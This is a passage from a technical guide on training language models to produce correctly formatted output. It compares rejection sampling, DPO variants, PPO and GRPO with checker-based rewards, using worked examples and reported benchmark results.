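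The same bias appears in mathematics, where developers have used rejection sampling heavily. *DART-Math* (2024) examined MetaMathQA, a training set built partly this way, and found that it had no sampled answers for more than half of the hardest questions. Yet with enough tries, the models in the study produced a correct answer to over 99% of the questions in a related test.

One remedy is to draw more samples for hard prompts. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a procedure that can draw two samples for every prompt, ten more for those still unsolved, and another hundred for any that remain. A prompt with a 5% pass rate then yields at least one passing sample 99.7% of the time, and one with a 1% pass rate does so 68% of the time. Most easy prompts need only the first two samples.

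The developer can also raise the pass rate. Wang and colleagues increased the share of prompts that yielded a passing answer from 55% to 79% by putting one of the model's own wrong answers in the prompt as a demonstration. Meta's strict filter on Llama 3's coding data removed a disproportionate number of difficult prompts and made benchmark results worse, so the team revised responses to some of the hardest prompts until the responses passed.

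### Learning only from successes

The model never trains on the rejected answers, so nothing in its data marks `"10"` as an error. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out that this method does not explicitly penalise an error, even if the rejected samples keep repeating it.

The model still gets some indirect pressure against the error. Probabilities sum to one, so making the passing answers more likely makes the failing ones less likely as a group. If all the passing answers are kept, the first update on fresh samples has the same average direction as an update from a basic form of reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward. But rejection sampling then makes many more updates on the same samples, which won't reflect a different error that becomes common during training.

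*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) directly compared rejection sampling with GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Base. The task was to filter and transform a range of integers and report a single number. Both methods used the same 100 prompts and checker, with 19,200 sampled answers each. Chaudhry tried nine settings for each version of rejection sampling and only one for GRPO, so poor tuning of rejection sampling is unlikely to explain the result.

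Trained on a mix of easy and hard prompts, GRPO scored 78.8% on the test and rejection sampling 69.6%, compared with 67.3% for the untrained base model. Across the three sets of prompts, GRPO beat rejection sampling by 8 to 11 points, and most of its gain over the base model came from hard problems. The bias toward easy prompts also appears in this training data, where hard prompts made up 34 of the 100 prompts but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 answers that rejection sampling kept, even with 192 samples per prompt.

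On a subset of 73 prompts that the base model sometimes solved, three rounds of rejection sampling, with new samples drawn after each round, recovered 3.2 points of GRPO's 10.9-point lead, or about 30%. Stale data therefore explain part of the gap. The rest could come from GRPO learning from failures or from it refreshing its samples 300 times, but Chaudhry's experiment doesn't separate the two.

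This experiment used one small model on one artificial task, and the checker tested only the number in each answer, not its format. Even so, the share of sampled answers with an explicit answer line rose modestly after rejection sampling, from 77% to between 82% and 85%. A checker that also required this line would probably have raised the share further.

More rounds of fine-tuning on the top answers can also narrow the model's output to whatever scores highest, even if it reads unnaturally. A format checker doesn't assess content, so it wouldn't penalize a model that answered the chickpea request with hummus every time. Keeping varied answers and mixing in ordinary SFT data should reduce this risk.

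### What the method has been worth in practice

The Allen Institute for AI tried rejection sampling in 2024 while developing Tülu 3 and found minimal gains for the compute required. The team sampled new answers to its SFT prompts, ranked them together with the original answers using a reward model or a language model, and trained on the best. It could use the rest to make preference pairs. Publicly available judge models were sometimes poor at picking the best answer. Including the original answer among the candidates worked much better than choosing from the new answers alone, which suggests that many of the new answers were no better than the originals.

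That result concerns selection by judges, so it is weak evidence about selection by a format checker. It may also reflect how much of the method is unpublished. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the literature poorly documents how to choose the prompts and the reward model. Lambert, who led the Tülu 3 work, knows of no fully open reproduction of the method and suspects that training the reward model involves subtle tricks.

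Meta's experience with code suggests that a reliable check is valuable. Training Llama 3 405B on its own generated data did not help and could make it worse. Meta then ran the programs through syntax checks and tests, asked the model to correct the failures, and kept only the dialogues that passed. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision.

To build SFT data for Olmo 3 in 2025, the Allen Institute had QwQ-32B, a separate reasoning model, answer prompts with checkable constraints, and kept only the answers that passed the checkers. To see what each dataset contributed, the team fine-tuned an earlier model on 100,000 reasoning examples, with and without up to 100,000 examples from one other source. Adding one of the checked instruction-following sets raised the IFEval score from 35.7% to 70.4%, while adding ordinary chat data raised it only to 48.8%. With the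 checked set, however, the score on a coding test fell from 35.4% to 25.0%, so a developer would not want to use it alone.

The 35-point gain is large, but it doesn't measure the effect of rejection sampling alone. QwQ-32B generated the answers, so some of the gain could come from training on another model's outputs rather than from the filtering, and the experiment had no unfiltered version for comparison. The prompts also followed a Tülu 3 recipe built around IFEval's own 25 kinds of instruction. When the institute removed all the data made with that family of recipes, including maths and code data, from Tülu 3 8B's SFT stage, its IFEval score fell from 72.8% to 53.6%, but its score on a separate set of unfamiliar constraints barely changed, from 17.6% to 18.0%. This narrowness matters less to a developer who needs one known schema, because they can train the model on the same requirements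 it will meet in use.

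## Training on preference pairs (DPO)

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on preference pairs, so it uses the failed answers that rejection sampling throws away. In the procedure from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues' *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the developer samples two answers per prompt from the SFT model, asks people which is better, and trains on the resulting pairs. If the pairs come from a public dataset built with another model, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune on the preferred answers, so that the starting model is closer to the data.

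### From a reward to a loss

RLHF and DPO both aim to earn a high reward without moving the policy far from the reference model. For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives to an answer y, π₀(y) the probability under the frozen reference model, and r(y) the reward. The parameter β, which Meta set to 0.1 for Llama 3, controls how strongly training holds the policy near the reference.

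1. **State the goal.** Over answers sampled from the policy, maximise the average of r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)). The average of the log ratio is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.
2. **Solve it.** The best possible policy is π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z. It multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by Z so that the probabilities sum to one. Z is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it in practice.
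3. **Turn the solution round.** Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. The reward is now written in terms of the policy that would be best for it.
4. **Bring in the preferences.** The Bradley-Terry model, a common model of comparisons, puts the probability that people prefer the chosen answer at σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. Both answers have the same prompt and therefore the same Z, which cancels.
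5. **Fit the policy to the data.** Replace π* with the policy in training and make the observed preferences as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is −log σ(m), where the margin m is

> m = β [ log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)) ]

Each training step raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected answer's, both with weight βσ(−m). Both updates change the same parameters, so either log-probability can move in the wrong direction. The weight shrinks as the margin m grows, so pairs that the policy already separates well have less influence. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

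The derivation of DPO suits human preferences better than labels from a format checker. People disagree, so a finite reward gap can explain their choices. A checker always ranks valid output above invalid output, and the Bradley-Terry model gives that ranking a probability of 1 only when the reward gap is infinite. With such labels, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and only the length of training and the learning rate limit that growth.

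### A lower loss and a less likely answer

Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose training then lowers the log-probability of the correct (chosen) answer by 2 and that of the rejected answer by 12. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (−2 + 12) = 1, and the loss falls to 0.31 even though the model is now about seven times less likely to write the correct answer.

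| Change in log-probability, chosen | Change, rejected | Loss | The chosen answer has become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | – |
| +1 | −9 | 0.31 | 2.7 times more likely |
| −2 | −12 | 0.31 | 7.4 times less likely |
| −20 | −30 | 0.31 | 485 million times less likely |

The last three rows have the same loss because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports both log-probabilities falling in real training runs of Pythia-410M, a small open model, on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. A developer can catch this by logging the chosen answer's log-probability separately, since the loss curve looks normal either way.

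A fall in probability is harmful only when the lost probability goes to replies that break the format. The chickpea request has millions of acceptable replies, and if the probability goes to other correctly formatted recipes, the checker's results won't change.

### Answers that differ by one character

Suppose the chosen answer has `"minutes": 10`, the rejected one has `"minutes": "10"`, and everything else is the same. The tokens before the difference contribute identical terms to the margin, so they cancel. At the difference, training favours the digit over the quotation mark, as intended. The same tokens then follow in both answers, and training pushes their probability up in the chosen answer and down in the rejected one. But the preceding text differs by only a character or two, so the model's internal state is almost the same in both, and pushing down the probability of a closing bracket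 in the rejected answer also pushes it down in the chosen one.

The size of the effect depends on two gradients, g for the chosen answer and h for the rejected one. Each is the direction of parameter change that raises that answer's log-probability fastest. A small DPO step moves the parameters along g − h, which changes the chosen answer's log-probability in proportion to |g|² − g·h. The chosen answer therefore becomes less likely whenever g·h is larger than |g|². In *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) use an existing term, gradient entanglement, for this coupling.

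For example, g might have length 1 and h length 1.2. If the answers have little in common and the cosine between g and h is 0.2, the chosen answer gains 0.76 units and the rejected one loses 1.20. If the answers are nearly identical and the cosine is 0.95, the chosen answer loses 0.14 and the rejected one loses 0.30, so the margin grows only because the rejected answer falls faster.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists three studies that attribute falling likelihoods to pairs of similar answers, though they measure similarity in different ways. It also notes that the fall tends to hurt performance in mathematics and reasoning, where few answers are correct. JSON syntax is similar, because only one or two tokens are legal at many points in an object.

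Meta discarded preference pairs with similar responses when it trained Llama 3. This is sensible for general chat, but in training for format it removes the pairs that best isolate the mistake. If the rejected reply differs from the chosen one in content, length and tone as well as in one pair of quotation marks, the model gets little signal that the quotation marks were the problem.

### Where the lost probability goes

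Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) argue in *3D-Properties* that as DPO continues, the rejected answer's probability drops drastically, training degrades into merely suppressing that answer, and probability disperses to answers that appear in no pair. Their argument starts from the slope of the loss with respect to each answer's probability. The two slopes have opposite signs, and the rejected answer's slope is π(chosen)/π(rejected) times as steep as the chosen answer's. If the chosen answer has probability 0.2 and the rejected answer 0.01, it is twenty times as steep. As the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, its slope grows without limit (for β below 1) while the chosen answer's slope vanishes.

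This exaggerates the imbalance. The slopes of the loss with respect to the two answers' log-probabilities are always equal and opposite, as the weight in Rafailov and colleagues' gradient shows, and both shrink as the margin grows. The effect on the chosen answer's probability then depends on how the network's parameters link the two answers.

Yan and colleagues' toy experiment is better evidence. They trained a small network with four prompts and ten possible answers, two of which never appeared in the preference data. The chosen answers rose in probability at first and then fell, while the two unseen answers rose. But the run lasted 500 epochs. Developers often make a single pass over their preference pairs, so an ordinary run may stop before the decline begins.

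*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a starker example, in which a model has only three possible answers and the data contain one pair, with A preferred to B.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The policy that PPO finds | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The DPO loss here is log(1 + (π(B)/π(A))^β), which is zero whenever B has zero probability, however the rest is divided between A and C. The original objective rules out the middle row because its KL penalty becomes infinite if the policy gives any probability to an answer to which the reference model gives none. The DPO loss does not rule it out, because it includes only the answers in the data. More generally, Xu and colleagues prove that every policy PPO can find also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot find every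 policy that does so. In a slightly larger test with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23.

The proof is about which policies minimise the loss, and Yan and colleagues object that it doesn't explain how training would reach a bad one. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) works out the individual training steps. Ma, Shi and colleagues agree that DPO overrates unseen answers but attribute this to its uneven gradients. In their formula, each answer's change in probability is proportional to the probability it already has, so C, which starts at zero, would stay there. Even if C started slightly above zero, the formula implies that it would lose probability as soon as A became more likely than B.

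DPO can make answers outside the preference pair more likely if the rejected answer starts out more likely than the chosen one. Suppose a model gives 5% to the chosen answer, 60% to the rejected one and 35% to all other answers. If training raises the chosen answer's logit by 1 and lowers the rejected answer's by 1, these become 19%, 31% and 50%. The chosen answer gains 14 percentage points, and the other answers together gain 15. Format training often starts from this position, with the model's usual mistake as the rejected answer and a stronger model's reply as the chosen one.

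Ma and colleagues assume that training can change each answer's score almost independently of the others. This simplification is reasonable for unrelated answers but fails for two JSON objects that differ by one character. The counterexample is therefore weak evidence about DPO in general, though stronger evidence about nearly identical pairs.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that the DPO loss also follows from a different goal, which applies the penalty only to answers in the data. The best policy under that goal gives every answer in the data, including the chosen one, at most 1/e (37%) of its original probability, provided some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward. Such an answer almost certainly exists for a request as open as two chickpea recipes. The paper proposes a modified loss, SquaredPO,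 whose penalty tightens as an answer's probability drops. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained to summarise Reddit posts, SquaredPO reduced the fall in probability and performed about as well as DPO.

### Faults that developers met, and their repairs

While training Llama 3 with DPO, Meta found format faults in which the model sometimes repeated the end of its answer and sometimes stopped abruptly. Meta traced both faults to the special tokens that mark a message's header and end. These tokens appear in both the chosen and the rejected answer, so the loss pushes their probability up and down at once. Meta masked them, leaving them out of the DPO loss for both answers.

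Meta also added a likelihood term, the negative log-probability of the chosen answer multiplied by 0.2, partly to maintain the desired formatting. In the worked example, the chosen answer's log-probability fell by 2, so the term adds 0.4 and the total loss rises from 0.69 to 0.71 instead of falling. This calculation sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens. If the training code averages them instead, the term adds only 0.004 for a 100-token answer, and the same coefficient has almost no effect. Anyone who copies the 0.2 should check whether their code sums or averages.

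In a toy test in *Rethinking DPO* (2025), plain DPO shifted probability to unseen answers, while DPO with an added likelihood term did not. But with a real language model, the added term let the policy drift away from the reference model.

### Training only on the format

Ant Group's Ling Team (2025), in *Every FLOP Counts*, ran a separate DPO stage for format. After ordinary DPO, their models still had trouble with formatting instructions and response structure. The team built pairs with identical reasoning but different formatting, then masked everything except the format-specific portions. This kept the model from learning to avoid sound reasoning when an answer was rejected for bad formatting.

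The team tested the model after each stage on seven exams and benchmarks that impose formatting requirements. Scores are in per cent.

| Test | SFT | After DPO | After the format stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | 64.78 | 65.76 | 67.67 |
| CMATH | 94.72 | 95.26 | 95.63 |
| MATH | 78.98 | 80.16 | 80.62 |
| CN Middle School 24 | 59.41 | 70.30 | 73.27 |
| GaoKao | 51.65 | 57.14 | 63.74 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.30 | 43.41 | 44.89 |
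| Minerva Math | 40.81 | 40.07 | 41.18 |

All seven scores rose after the format stage, but most of the gains are small. The largest was 6.6 points on GaoKao. Scores on that test fit a total of 91 questions, so the gain is six answers, little more than one standard error. If the tests were independent, all seven scores would be unlikely to rise by chance, so the stage probably helped. But exam scores reflect format only where a badly formatted answer loses a mark, so they don't show how often the model still broke the format.

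Meta and the Ling Team both masked text that the two answers in a pair share. Meta masked the formatting tokens, which were the same in both answers, while the Ling Team masked everything except the formatting tokens, which differed. Applying the same principle to the chickpea pair means including the tokens around the number in the loss and masking the ingredients.

Saini and colleagues use a mask that could do the reverse. They leave out of the loss every token type that makes up more than 0.2% of the response tokens in a sample of the training data, which is about 50 types for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model to compare chat answers, this raised the win rate from 50.4% with plain DPO to 53.1%. Masking 50 random types gave 50.2%. Masking about 25 of the most frequent types gave 48.2% and about 100 gave 42.7%, both worse than plain DPO, so the threshold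 needs retuning for each new dataset.

The masked token types include commas, colons, quotation marks, line breaks, backticks, the asterisks that make text bold, and the token that ends an answer. Saini and colleagues justify the mask by showing that fragments made only of frequent tokens predict human preferences barely better than chance, at 51.7%. That is plausible for chat, where commas rarely decide which answer people prefer. But in the chickpea pair, the mask would drop the opening quotation mark that makes `"10"` wrong. A developer who wants the benefit for chat should at least exempt punctuation from the mask on format data.

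### Pairs for requests with several constraints

The chickpea request has several requirements, and two sampled answers may each break a different one. One reply has the right fields but opens with "Sure!", while another has no greeting but puts the minutes in quotation marks, so neither is a good chosen answer. Choosing the reply that meets more requirements doesn't solve this. If the chosen reply meets requirements A, B, C and D but breaks E and F, and the rejected reply meets D, E and F, the pair partly teaches the model to break E and F.

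Accepting only flawless answers as chosen yields few pairs when a query has many constraints, because a weak model seldom writes a flawless answer to such a query. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, sampled five answers to each of 5,000 queries from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Of the queries with fewer than five constraints, 59% gave a pair with a flawless chosen answer, compared with 23% of those with five or more.

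Their method changes the request to suit the answer:

1. Sample several answers and test each against every constraint.
2. Take two answers that differ on at least one constraint, and make one of them the chosen answer.
3. Reverse every constraint that the chosen answer breaks. If it is too long for "fewer than 200 words", the request now asks for at least 200.
4. Train on the pair with the new request, under which the chosen answer is flawless.
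5. Swap the two answers and repeat, which gives a second pair.

The loss also subtracts 0.05 from the margin for each constraint on which the two answers differ, so that training pushes answers further apart when they differ on more constraints.

The table compares this with ordinary DPO. SysBench tests whether a model follows standing instructions throughout a conversation, and its figures are the percentage of requests for which the model met every constraint. Multi-IF extends IFEval to three turns, and its figures average the strict and loose scores.

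| Model | SysBench: before → DPO → reversed | Multi-IF: before → DPO → reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 → 66.7 → 71.3 | 66.6 → 66.7 → 69.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.1 → 75.1 → 81.8 | 75.6 → 75.9 → 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.6 → 63.1 → 67.2 | 63.2 → 63.1 → 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.2 → 79.2 → 81.0 | 75.2 → 76.1 → 78.4 |

Ordinary DPO helped a lot on SysBench, which resembles the training data, but hardly at all on Multi-IF. Reversal added 2 to 3 points on Multi-IF for all four models. When each method used 5,000 pairs, the 8B model still scored 70.9% on SysBench with reversal and 66.7% with ordinary DPO, so having more pairs doesn't fully explain reversal's advantage.

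Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether answers met the constraints, so some labels are probably wrong. A checker would be more reliable for format. Some format rules have no sensible opposite. A user might reasonably ask for the minutes as text, but no user would ask for JSON with a stray comma. For syntax errors, it is better to correct the answer than to reverse the rule.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, also alter the request, but not always to its opposite. They change one constraint at a time so that the sets of permitted answers stand in a particular relation. With an original limit of under 100 words, for example:

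- under 150 words permits everything the original does and more (containment)
- 80 to 150 words permits some of the same answers (partial overlap)
- over 150 words permits none of them (disjoint)

They then choose pairs of answers from different regions. For the original limit and the overlapping one, a 90-word answer satisfies both requests, while a 120-word answer satisfies only the altered one. Under the original request, the 90-word answer is chosen and the 120-word answer is rejected. Under the altered request, the 120-word answer can be chosen over a 60-word answer. The model is therefore trained on examples in which the same text succeeds or fails depending on the exact wording of the limit, a distinction the erratic models in Dong and colleagues' word-limit experiment got wrong.

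DeepSeek v3.1 writes a separate Python checker for each constraint, and each checker must get at least five of six test cases right. In a trial on 108 answers, the combined checks passed no bad answers but wrongly rejected 15 of the 81 good ones. When the checks are used to select chosen answers, such errors waste samples but add no bad examples. They are riskier when the checks are used to select rejected answers, because a good answer labelled as rejected teaches the model to avoid a correct format.

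Li and colleagues trained on 433 IFEval prompts and tested on the other 108. The scores below are the percentage of prompts where the model met every constraint. AutoIF, an earlier method, also builds pairs with generated checkers.

| Pairs used for DPO | Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | Qwen2.5-7B, IFBench | Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | Llama-3.1-8B, IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.2 | 26.5 | 80.6 | 22.5 |
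| Plain pass/fail pairs | 75.7 | 24.8 | 81.5 | 23.8 |
| AutoIF | 74.1 | 31.3 | 84.3 | 35.7 |
| Cross-relational pairs | 90.7 | 32.0 | 88.0 | 36.4 |

For Qwen, the cross-relational pairs beat plain pass/fail pairs by 15 points on IFEval, with the same 12,000 training examples. Most of that advantage is on familiar kinds of constraint. On IFBench, which tests constraints the models had not practised, the cross-relational method beat AutoIF by only 0.7 points for each model, a gap far too small to show which is better. The IFEval result is more relevant to a developer with one fixed schema.

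### Online DPO

All the methods so far can run on a file of pairs that the developer prepares once, which goes stale as the policy changes. Online DPO replaces the pairs during training:

1. Sample several answers per prompt from the current policy.
2. Score them with a checker or a reward model.
3. Pair a passing answer with a failing one, or the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring.
4. Run DPO on these pairs for a limited number of steps.
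5. Return to the first step with the updated policy.

The developer can draw new samples after every batch or only after a full pass over the prompts. Between rounds, the reference model can remain the original SFT model, which limits the total drift, or become a copy of the latest policy, which lets the model move further each round. Stopping after one round takes less compute. Saini and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from the starting model, paired the best with the worst according to a reward model, and trained on those pairs once. Such pairs are on-policy at the start but become less so as training changes the model.

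When a checker labels the samples, a prompt yields a preference pair only if at least one sample passes and at least one fails. If each of K samples passes independently with probability *p*, the chance of this is 1 − *p*^K − (1 − *p*)^K.

| Pass rate per sample | Chance of a usable pair in 5 samples | In 16 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 56% |
| 50% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 41% | 81% |
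| 98% | 10% | 28% |

DPO mostly drops the easy prompts that fill a rejection sampling training set, because each pair needs one response that passes and one that fails. Late in training, at a 98% pass rate, nine prompts in ten yield no pair from five samples, so each further gain takes more sampling than the last. Developers can sample more from the prompts that still fail, or write harder ones.

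Falling likelihoods are probably less of a problem with fresh pairs. Yan and colleagues point out that a rejected answer sampled from the policy starts with a fairly high probability, so it takes longer to reach the region where their toy model went wrong. In Ma and colleagues' simulation, DPO behaved similarly to PPO only when the pairs came from the model's own distribution.

The one direct comparison for format, however, favors a fixed file of pairs over online training. When Li and colleagues ran their method online, Qwen2.5-7B reached 76.9% on IFEval, against 90.7% with a fixed file, and Llama-3.1-8B reached 85.8% against 88.0%. Llama's IFBench score was also lower online, at 27.6% against 36.4%, while Qwen's was about the same. But DeepSeek v3.1, a far larger model, wrote answers for the fixed file, whereas the online runs relied on the small models' own answers. The two setups therefore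 differed in both the freshness of the pairs and the quality of the chosen answers, and quality seems to have mattered more here.

Chosen answers from another source can also harm the model if they differ too much from its own. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a 1.9-billion-parameter model that Bilibili trained to decline unsafe requests. With human-written refusals as the chosen answers, the model refused too often and lost other skills. The team got better results by using a system prompt to make the model write its own refusals. A temporary system prompt that spells out the schema, as in rejection sampling, should likewise produce correct chosen answers in the model's own style.

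## Training by reinforcement learning (RLHF and automatic checkers)

Online DPO alternates between sampling and training, and trains on only one pair of answers from each group of samples. Reinforcement learning uses every sample, raising the probability of answers that receive a higher reward than expected and lowering the probability of those that receive a lower one.

### Fitting the reward model

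Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by replacing its last layer, which predicts tokens, with one that outputs a single score. They then train it on preference pairs. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, use the standard loss for one pair:

> log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

This is the DPO loss with the difference between two scores in place of the margin. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. The loss depends only on the difference, so no fixed score separates a correct format from a broken one.

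### The PPO update

RLHF maximises the objective from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO, the average of r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)). The second term, the KL penalty, reduces the reward for an answer that the policy has become more likely to write than the reference model. At β = 0.05, an answer that has become 7.4 times as likely loses 0.1. PPO works towards this objective in small steps:

1. Sample answers to a batch of prompts, and record the probability that the policy gave to each token.
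2. Score each complete answer with the reward model and subtract the KL penalty.
3. Estimate an advantage for every token. A second network, the value network, reads the answer up to that point and predicts the final reward. The advantage is positive where the answer turned out better than predicted.
4. Update the policy, often in several passes over the batch.
5. Update the value network so that it predicts the rewards better, then discard the samples and start again.

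In step 4, let A be a token's advantage, and let ρ be its probability under the updated policy divided by its probability at sampling. PPO maximises the average of

> min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

Here clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is often 0.2. With that value, if a token had probability 0.50 and a positive advantage, raising its probability increases the objective up to 0.60 and has no further effect on it for that batch. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability stops increasing the objective at 0.40. The limits keep the policy from moving far on one batch, because the samples represent the policy less well as it changes.

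Malik and colleagues ran PPO on the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B with 17 different reward models. Reward models with middling and high benchmark scores produced similar results, close to those of the DPO version of Tülu 3. Results were much worse when the reward model and the policy were trained from different starting models, even if the reward model ranked near the top of the benchmark. Developers can't choose a reward model by its ranking alone.

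### Why preference scores miss format errors

Human preference pairs rarely differ only in format, so the scores of a reward model trained on them will change a lot with content, length and tone, but only a little when a comma is missing.

The objective magnifies that imbalance. If a feature of an answer changes the score by *d*, the best policy under the objective multiplies the odds of that feature by e^(*d*/β). Suppose a missing comma lowers the score by 0.1 and a friendly opening raises it by 0.5, whatever else the answer contains. At β = 0.05, the value Malik and colleagues used, the odds of a missing comma fall by a factor of 7.4, so a failure rate of 10% drops to 1.5%. The odds of a friendly opening rise by a factor of about 22,000, so its frequency goes from 1% of answers to 99.6%, and all of those answers fail to parse. Training normally stops well short of this optimum but moves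 toward it.

When tested, models that judge answers often fail to pick the one that meets a constraint. Malik and colleagues attached a constraint in the style of IFBench to each of 160 real user prompts, and collected one answer that met it and three that didn't. They checked by hand that meeting the constraint had not otherwise spoiled the answer. The 21 leading models in their ranking, which include language models acting as judges, picked the right answer between 35% and 66% of the time, with a median of 45%. Random choice would be right 25% of the time. The same models scored at least 88% on safety.

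*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder task, in which the scorer ranks about seven answers to one prompt by how well they meet its constraints. It reports the Kendall correlation with the correct order, where 1 is a perfect ranking and about 0 is a random one. People reached 0.755, the best language-model judge, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 0.609, and no dedicated reward model got above 0.2. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.2 means ordering 60% of pairs correctly. That agrees with the 54% to 60% in *Agentic Reward Modeling* for answers that broke a single requirement, though both tests also include constraints on style and content.

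### Using a checker as the reward

Checker-based RL replaces the reward model in step 2 with a program. Developers often pair it with GRPO, which has no value network. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The result is the advantage for every token in that answer, and the clipped update works as in PPO.

Suppose the model answers the chickpea request eight times and two answers pass. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average reward is 0.25. Each passing answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one −0.25.

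The checker doesn't identify which token was wrong, so every token in a reply that contains `"minutes": "10"` gets −0.25, including the correct brackets. But the same brackets appear in the passing replies, and the scores across the group add up to zero (2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25), so their effects on the brackets roughly cancel. They don't cancel exactly because the surrounding text differs from one reply to the next. The net effect is to make tokens that are more common in the failures, such as the stray quotation mark, less likely.

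If all eight answers fail or all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The chance of getting both passes and failures follows the same formula as the chance of getting a usable DPO pair. With eight answers, it is 34% at a pass rate of 5% and 15% at a pass rate of 98%.

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues discarded groups of responses that all received the same reward and kept sampling until the batch was full. Before training the 7B Think model, they also removed every prompt that the model answered correctly in more than five of eight attempts. This filter saves compute in a broad mixture of tasks, but it would be a poor choice for training a model to follow one schema almost perfectly. The chain of twenty calls needs a 99.74% pass rate per call, but a prompt with a 90% pass rate survives the filter only about 4% of the time, and one with a 98%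 pass rate almost never does.

The original form of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers pass, this changes their advantages from +0.75 to +1.73, and those of the failing answers from −0.25 to −0.58. Ettinger and colleagues left the division out because it gives extra weight to prompts that are very easy or very hard. That extra weight might help late in format training. When one answer in eight fails, the division changes its advantage from −0.875 to −2.65.

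Another way to get mixed groups is to make the samples more varied. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) draws the samples in a group at different temperatures and changes how the advantages are computed. It reports higher success rates on IFEval and other tests for models with 2 and 3 billion parameters, with the largest gains on complex instructions.

### All-or-nothing or partial reward

A checker can return more than pass or fail. For the chickpea request, it could give a quarter of a point for each of four tests: the whole reply parses as JSON, it holds exactly two recipes, each recipe has exactly the right fields, and all the values have the right types and ranges. Suppose four of the six failures put the minutes in quotation marks and the other two open with "Sure!". Those two don't parse, so they score zero on all four tests.

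| Output | Number in group | All-or-nothing reward (advantage) | Partial reward (advantage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1 (+0.75) | 1 (+0.375) |
| Minutes in quotation marks | 4 | 0 (−0.25) | 0.75 (+0.125) |
| Opens with "Sure!" | 2 | 0 (−0.25) | 0 (−0.625) |

Under partial reward, answers with quoted numbers score above the group's average, so training makes them more likely. Correct answers still get the larger push in this example, but not when they are rare. If 1% of answers are correct, 74% have quoted numbers and 25% open with "Sure!", each answer with quoted numbers has a smaller advantage than a correct one, but they are so common that together they get about 31 times as much upward push. All-or-nothing reward avoids this, but at a 1% pass rate, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer and so provide no training signal.

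Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that such middling outputs can stall training for an arbitrarily long time if the best output starts out rare enough. Training first concentrates probability on the middling output, and the updates then shrink because the policy's outputs hardly vary. The proof covers a simplified policy with one prompt and exact gradients.

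They also tested the idea on a real model, training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that each carried the same two IFBench constraints. The reward was either partial (0.5 for each constraint met) or all-or-nothing (1 only if both were met). When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, the model could end up learning only that one with partial reward, but could learn both with all-or-nothing reward. When the two were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work. In some runs, however, the model learned both constraints quickly with partial reward, while all-or-nothing reward failed.

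Shang and colleagues show that a middling output need not stop a model from learning the best one if the two have similar internal features. A recipe with `"10"` differs from a correct one by two characters, so learning to write the first probably helps the model learn the second. The model would be more likely to get stuck on a reply in a completely different notation.

Of the two main recipes for written constraints, Pyatkin and colleagues add up the rewards for the separate constraints, while Ettinger and colleagues give a reward of 1 only if the answer meets all of them. It makes sense to measure the pass rate for each constraint and for all of them together. If complete passes are common enough to appear in most groups, all-or-nothing reward matches the standard the developer cares about. If they are very rare, partial reward can get training started, and the developer can switch to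 all-or-nothing reward later.

### The IF-RLVR recipe

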